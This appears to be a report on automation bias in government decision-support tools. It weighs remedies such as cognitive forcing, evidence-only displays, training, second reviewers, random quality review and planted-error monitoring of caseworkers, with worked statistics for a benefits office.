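| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
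| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut over-reliance in this choice from 64% to 48%. For the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, when the AI was wrong, participants did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so losses on questions where the AI was right must have offset most of the gains on questions where it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, the share of right answers fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and the effects had stayed the same, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This rough estimate, based on rounded figures,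 suggests that an agency should be wary of adding forcing steps to a very accurate tool.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system slightly lower, but neither difference was significant. There was clearer evidence that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that chooses its interface based on staff satisfaction could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

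The benefit also depended on the person. On the complete task, forcing raised the share of correct answers to questions where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. A claimant's protection could therefore depend on whether the official who gets her file enjoys that kind of thinking.

Waiting 30 seconds on each of 40 files a day takes 20 minutes. Clicking a button takes almost no time, but it doesn't protect an official who clicks immediately out of habit.

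Language models make cognitive forcing harder because they can give a complete, ready-to-use answer at once. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who got direct answers came to rely on the system more over time and then missed even obvious errors, but he gives no figures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which examines forcing steps in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse, so adding steps isn't necessarily safer.

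### One benefits file, three displays

An invented case shows how these remedies could affect a decision. A claimant's bank statement shows a deposit of €1,800 that she didn't declare. A letter near the end of her file explains that it was an insurance payment for water damage. The tool reads bank data but not letters, so it wrongly gives her a high fraud score of 0.72.

The official sees only a score, "0.72: high risk". She doesn't know what the problem is, so she has to search the whole file. She will find the letter if she does, but with 30 other files waiting, she may refer the claimant for investigation without searching.

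Suppose the screen shows the score with a reason, such as "undeclared deposit of €1,800 in March". The official opens the bank statement, finds the deposit and concludes that the tool is right. She has really checked, in less than a minute, but the check has made her more confident in the wrong recommendation. A better explanation would be "deposit of €1,800, letters not checked", because it would show her where the tool might be wrong.

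She reads the file before seeing the score, finds the letter and records that she has no concerns. The tool then shows a score of 0.72, and she has good grounds to disagree because the letter gave her information the tool lacks. But if she had overlooked the letter and recorded a suspicion, the score would have supported her mistaken suspicion.

Now suppose the score is right. The letter is forged, and the same bank account appears in four other claims. The official who has already accepted the letter may stick to her decision if she sees only a number, but a note about the other claims would let her discover her mistake quickly. Reasons are therefore most useful when they include information that isn't in the file. One of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested asked for a first judgement and then showed reasons, but it did no better than the designs that used a button or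 a delay.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The software could also gather the evidence on both sides and leave the conclusion to the official. In the benefits case, the screen would show the deposit next to the insurer's letter, with no score. The Kentucky bail data suggest that withdrawing a recommendation can change decisions even when the underlying information stays the same.

In the closest test, Bansal and colleagues showed some participants the arguments for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, this did less harm than a one-sided explanation when the AI was wrong, but it also helped less when the AI was right. In the main experiment, overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. An adaptive version, which gave the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low, made people agree with low-confidence advice less often but didn't make their decisions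 more accurate.

The AI still recommended an answer in all of these versions, as it did in *Show me the evidence*, where participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict and choose to "do more research" instead of accepting it. In a hiring experiment summarised by Romeo and Conti, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) compared a single matching score with separate scores for education, skills and personality. People who saw the single score checked less, but their decisions were no worse.

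Evidence-only displays may also be less neutral than they look. If software picks four facts against a claimant and one in her favour, most officials will understand what it is recommending. Without a stated recommendation, an agency can't calculate rates of over-reliance or under-reliance, so it would have to measure whether decisions improve. Reading the evidence takes longer than reading a score, which reduces the savings that usually justify buying the tool.

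### Training on the tool's errors

Governments expect a lot from training, both in the EU's AI Act and elsewhere. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes a declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, that relies on training to reduce automation bias. There is little evidence that general lessons about AI help, and the study's comparison of cadets with the public can't isolate the effect of such lessons.

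The evidence for showing people specific errors is stronger. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, with 93 participants, people who knew the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Stressing participants' responsibility had no significant effect.

The order of the examples also matters. Nourani and colleagues (2022) showed 116 people either a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while the others made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A course of only spectacular failures may therefore teach officials to reject good advice. A fairer course would mix correct and wrong recommendations in realistic proportions, though if the tool is accurate, trainees would have to work through many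 files to see a few errors.

Other results in the review by Romeo and Conti are also discouraging. Telling radiologists good or bad things about AI before they read mammograms made no significant difference. In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, and feedback meant to adjust their trust didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn's (2024) survey experiment with 9,000 people found that those with little knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge were the best calibrated. If knowledge caused these differences, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

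Knowledge of the work itself may protect people from an algorithm's errors better than knowledge of AI. Among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with an AI system, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept its errors. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, but in a small experiment on loan decisions, students who received information about lending also relied less on wrong predictions. For a benefits office, this would mean spending more of its training budget on benefit rules and forged documents than on how the algorithm works.

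### Who took part in the experiments

Professionals certainly need help with wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. But researchers have tested many of the remedies only on other people:

| Remedy | Officials and other professionals | Online participants, students and others |
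|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No effect on police officers' trust; heatmaps misled radiologists when the AI was wrong | Raised acceptance of right and wrong advice; reduced over-reliance in hard mazes |
| Confidence levels | No test described here | Good results together with advice, but no separate test of the figure |
| Deciding first | Weakened wrong advice among doctors, but also made some cling to their own errors | Judgements made before wrong advice were more accurate |
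| Cognitive forcing | No test described here | Reduced over-reliance on one of two measures |
| Evidence without a recommendation | No test described here | Only tests that kept a recommendation |
| Training | General information about AI didn't change radiologists' decisions | Warnings about errors led to more checking in a hiring task |

The Dutch police officers are the only people in the middle column who make decisions that affect someone's liberty, and they were responding to invented incidents. None of these experiments changed the display for officials deciding real cases. The Colorado child-protection trial involved real cases, but every team with the tool heard the allegation before looking up the score, so the trial can't show whether that order helped.

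## Procedures and institutions that check the reviewers

Even after an agency improves its screens or training, somebody has to measure whether its staff catch the tool's errors, and then act on the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that governments shouldn't count on human review until an agency has shown that it works.

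### Green's argument

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. They all assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

Green argues that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. People often follow wrong advice, and when they depart from advice, they typically do so in the wrong cases, so giving them more discretion won't reliably help.

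Oversight rules can do harm if people can't reliably correct a tool's errors, because the rules make a flawed tool look safe enough to use. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had doubts about the risk assessment tool COMPAS but allowed it because judges could disregard its scores. Green thinks the court should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved.

Oversight rules also shift blame to front-line staff. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

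The evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, as he acknowledges, and the later Colorado trial found signs that a tool and its users together protected children better. But an agency that hasn't tested its own reviewers can't know whether they resemble Colorado's teams or the bail judges who mostly made things worse. Green also objects, independently of this evidence, that even perfect reviewers can't justify a tool whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance.

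### Showing that review works before using the tool

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before they use it. Some uses would be banned however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Agencies could leave routine decisions largely to a trustworthy tool, but they could not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need a lot of judgement. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the tool improved their decisions.

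The agency would test the tool on lay people first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. It would also have to monitor the reviewers after introducing the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this requirement on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

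The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has since taken a similar position. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that reviewers can't repair an unreliable or unlawful system, and supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. The paper offers practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published before the EU adopted its AI Act, proposed stricter measures, including randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems and no deployment where oversight couldn't prevent bias.

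One objection to laboratory tests is the staff time they require. A national benefits agency can easily spare 40 caseworkers for a day, but a town that employs six can't run a test of that size. Towns that buy the same tool could share a test, though the result might not hold in an office with twice the workload.

Delay can also hurt people. The Colorado trial covered about 3,300 children a year. If its fragile result on extreme harm is right, delaying the tool for everyone by a year would have left about 30 more children with the most extreme harm scores. But delaying Robodebt by a year would have spared people a year of its harm. An agency can reduce the harm from waiting by introducing a tool for a random half of cases, as Colorado did, so that the trial provides the evidence.

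The most serious objection is that Green's default may leave worse human decisions in place. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, yet Green would require evidence to justify using the tool and none to justify leaving decisions to the judges. He replies that agencies that reject a tool can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but his proposal doesn't require them to. It would be fairer to make agencies measure and publish how well staff decide both with and without the tool.

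### A second reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can assess the case separately.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested two kinds of second check in the laboratory. Participants searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person searching after the first. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, the pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, that person spent less time searching than the first, although the pairs still found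 more targets than people working alone. Skitka's pairs in the flight simulator did no better than people working alone. Having the second person check without seeing the first one's marks therefore looks more promising, though Cymek's participants weren't checking a computer's recommendations.

The agency also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Take the reviewer from the 1,000-case example, who catches 60% of wrong recommendations and rejects 4% of correct ones. Suppose her colleagues have the same rates and their mistakes are unrelated to hers:

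| Rule for overriding the tool | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Either of two can override | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Both must agree to override | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 18 | 4 | 22 |

The tool alone makes 50 errors in the 1,000 files. Letting either reviewer override it catches the most tool errors but produces the highest total number of errors. A third reviewer would have to read only about 97 of the files and would bring the total down to 22. In practice the gains would be smaller, because two reviewers' mistakes are usually related.

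A disagreement doesn't show who is right. Two of the people who ran a randomised trial in King County, around Seattle, write on Stanford Law School's website that half of the county's food safety inspectors reviewed each other's work for 16 weeks. According to a Stanford Law School summary, inspectors were inconsistent even when they observed identical conditions.

### Fifteen years of random checks on veterans' appeals

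Random checks on decisions have had a large field test, although it involved no algorithm. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) found in *Quality review of mass adjudication* that the reviews made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed further or how often a court reversed the decision.

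Internal records suggested that the reason was a conflict between correcting errors and meeting the accuracy target, because the programme also produced the Board's official accuracy figure. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus conclude that the Board had no incentive to improve. An agency that checks its own reviewers could easily create the same conflict, so the people who look for errors shouldn't answer to a manager who benefits when they find few.

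The study compared selected drafts with the rest, so it can't show whether the chance of being checked led judges to write all their drafts more carefully. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, later found that the Board still checked a random sample every month but hadn't fully assessed what caused the common errors.

### Planting known errors

An agency can measure how many errors its staff miss by planting some. Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage. Security officers get immediate feedback, and EU rules require those who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

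*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. However, 51 officers who rated a sample of the images found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

Planted files that are easy to recognise as fakes make staff look better at catching errors than they are. Suppose caseworkers recognise 34% of the planted files as fakes and catch the errors in all of them, but miss the errors in 40% of the rest. The agency would measure a miss rate of about 26%, although its staff miss 40% of realistic errors.

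The EDPS presents threat image projection as a way to keep reviewers alert. The ICO's audit advice, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, proposes measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch over time. Airports' use of threat image projection shows that an organisation can plant errors routinely, but not that doing so leads officers to find more real threats. None of the trials of decision-support tools described so far planted errors in officials' real caseloads, and the closest case was the accidental software fault in Allegheny County.

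### A monitoring scheme for one benefits office

Suppose ten caseworkers each handle 20 recommendations a day, or about 4,000 a month between them. Each month the agency adds 100 planted files. Half wrongly recommend refusing a claim, and the other half wrongly recommend paying one. The agency makes each file from a different closed claim, changing the names and adding a mistake of a kind the tool makes. Staff know that some files are planted but not which ones, and the computer cancels every decision on them before it affects anyone.

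The agency can tolerate a miss rate of 20% but not 40%. It investigates when staff miss at least 30% of the planted errors in either direction. Chance can still mislead it in two ways:

| Planted errors | Misses that trigger an investigation | Chance that an office missing 20% triggers one | Chance that an office missing 40% escapes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% | 13% |
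| 50 | 15 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 30 | 1% | 1% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which treats each planted file as a separate trial. A standard approximation gives the number needed to keep both risks at about 5%:

*n* ≈ *z*²(√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.4, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *z* = 1.645, this comes to 54, so about 50 planted errors of each kind are enough for the office as a whole. At 12 minutes a file, the 100 files take 20 hours of staff time a month, plus the time to prepare them.

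The scheme needs longer to judge individual caseworkers fairly. Each caseworker sees only five planted errors of each kind a month, so it would take ten months to collect 50 of each kind. A published monthly ranking of caseworkers would mostly reflect luck.

The test also does not measure under-reliance, which is how often staff reject correct recommendations. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 8% with the same certainty would take about 370 planted files with correct recommendations. Re-examining a random sample of real cases in which staff overrode the recommendation would take less work.

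If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the office gets about 200 real errors a month alongside the 100 planted ones. But if it is wrong in only 1%, the planted errors outnumber the 40 real ones, and staff may learn to distrust a good tool. An office with a tool that accurate should spread the planted files over several months. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach a reviewer. If the software sends staff only the cases it is unsure about, the office learns nothing from errors planted there about the cases that nobody sees.

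When the office fails the test, someone needs the power to do more than correct individual files. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the recruiter can ignore the software's assessment of one applicant, while a separate overseer monitors the whole system and can switch the assessment off.

### Written reasons, time limits and protection for staff

Organisations could adopt several other procedures, but none of the trials described so far tested them on officials deciding real cases with a tool. This applies to written reasons, caseload limits, audits of overrides by group, feedback on outcomes, protection for staff, and notice and appeal. (An agency may have run such a test without publishing it.)

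*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with a recommendation. This would remove the imbalance in the Home Office's IPIC tool. The EDPS partly keeps that imbalance, since it mentions an explanation only for rejected outputs. The ICO asks for a log of overrides with reasons. It also asks for a record of what reviewers considered in their final decisions, which could cover acceptances too.

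Writing a reason takes time, and staff can easily paste in a standard sentence. At a minute each, writing reasons for the 932 acceptances in the 1,000-case example would take more than 15 hours. An agency could instead require reasons only for decisions that harm someone, and ask the official to cite a document the tool didn't use, which would be harder to do without opening the file.

The EDPS and the ICO both say reviewers need enough time, but neither gives a number. An agency can calculate one. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can check 35 files in a seven-hour day, and a quota of 70 leaves six minutes for each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have, and not treating the step as human review if a competent person couldn't finish it in the time available. An on-screen minimum time is less useful because a reviewer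 can wait it out without reading, but it would prevent batch rejections like Cigna's.

Staff must also be able to disagree with a recommendation without risking their jobs. The EDPS describes a tool that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding a recommendation should not harm a staff member's career, including where staff have output targets. In practice, if an override takes extra time, an agency would have to count that time towards the caseworker's quota.

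The EDPS wants organisations to respond to a mistake by investigating the alerts, procedures and design before they blame the reviewer. This could protect careless staff as well as careful ones. Green is more moderate and would still hold officials accountable, but only for what the agency could reasonably expect of them.

### Audits by group and feedback on outcomes

Green wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities. Such an audit also has to sample accepted recommendations, where selective adherence can go undetected. The ICO found a related problem in recruitment. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, an employer may weigh a successful candidate's application properly while a manager rejects low-scoring candidates with a click. An audit of only the people hired would cover the careful reviews and miss those rejections.

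Planted files could make these audits more precise. The agency can put the same file into the queue under different names, as the Dutch researchers did in their surveys, so that differences in evidence can't explain any difference in treatment. If staff miss 40% of planted errors for one group and 20% for the other, the agency would need about 80 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several months of the benefits office's scheme would provide enough for two large groups, but probably not for a small minority.

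Laboratory experiments offer little support for the idea that feedback on outcomes helps staff learn when to trust a tool. Such feedback made no detectable difference in the small bail experiment. The Parliament Magazine piece describes another experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

Feedback on real outcomes may also make bail judges harsher, because it shows what released defendants did but not what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Planted files avoid this problem because the agency knows the right answer to each one, whether lenient or harsh, and can reveal it the same day.

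### Notice and appeal

The EDPS recommends that organisations give people clear ways to appeal and to report errors, and that they use those reports to correct the system. An appeal lets someone supply a fact that both the tool and the official lacked, such as the reason for a bank transfer. To do that, the person needs to know that the agency used a tool and which fact counted against them.

Appeals are a poor way to find errors. Green points out that they place the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. At the appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth complaint, an agency that wrongly refused 1,000 people would hear from about two of them. The agency could learn much more by re-examining a few hundred randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed. It could then pay people whose claims it had wrongly refused without waiting for them to complain.
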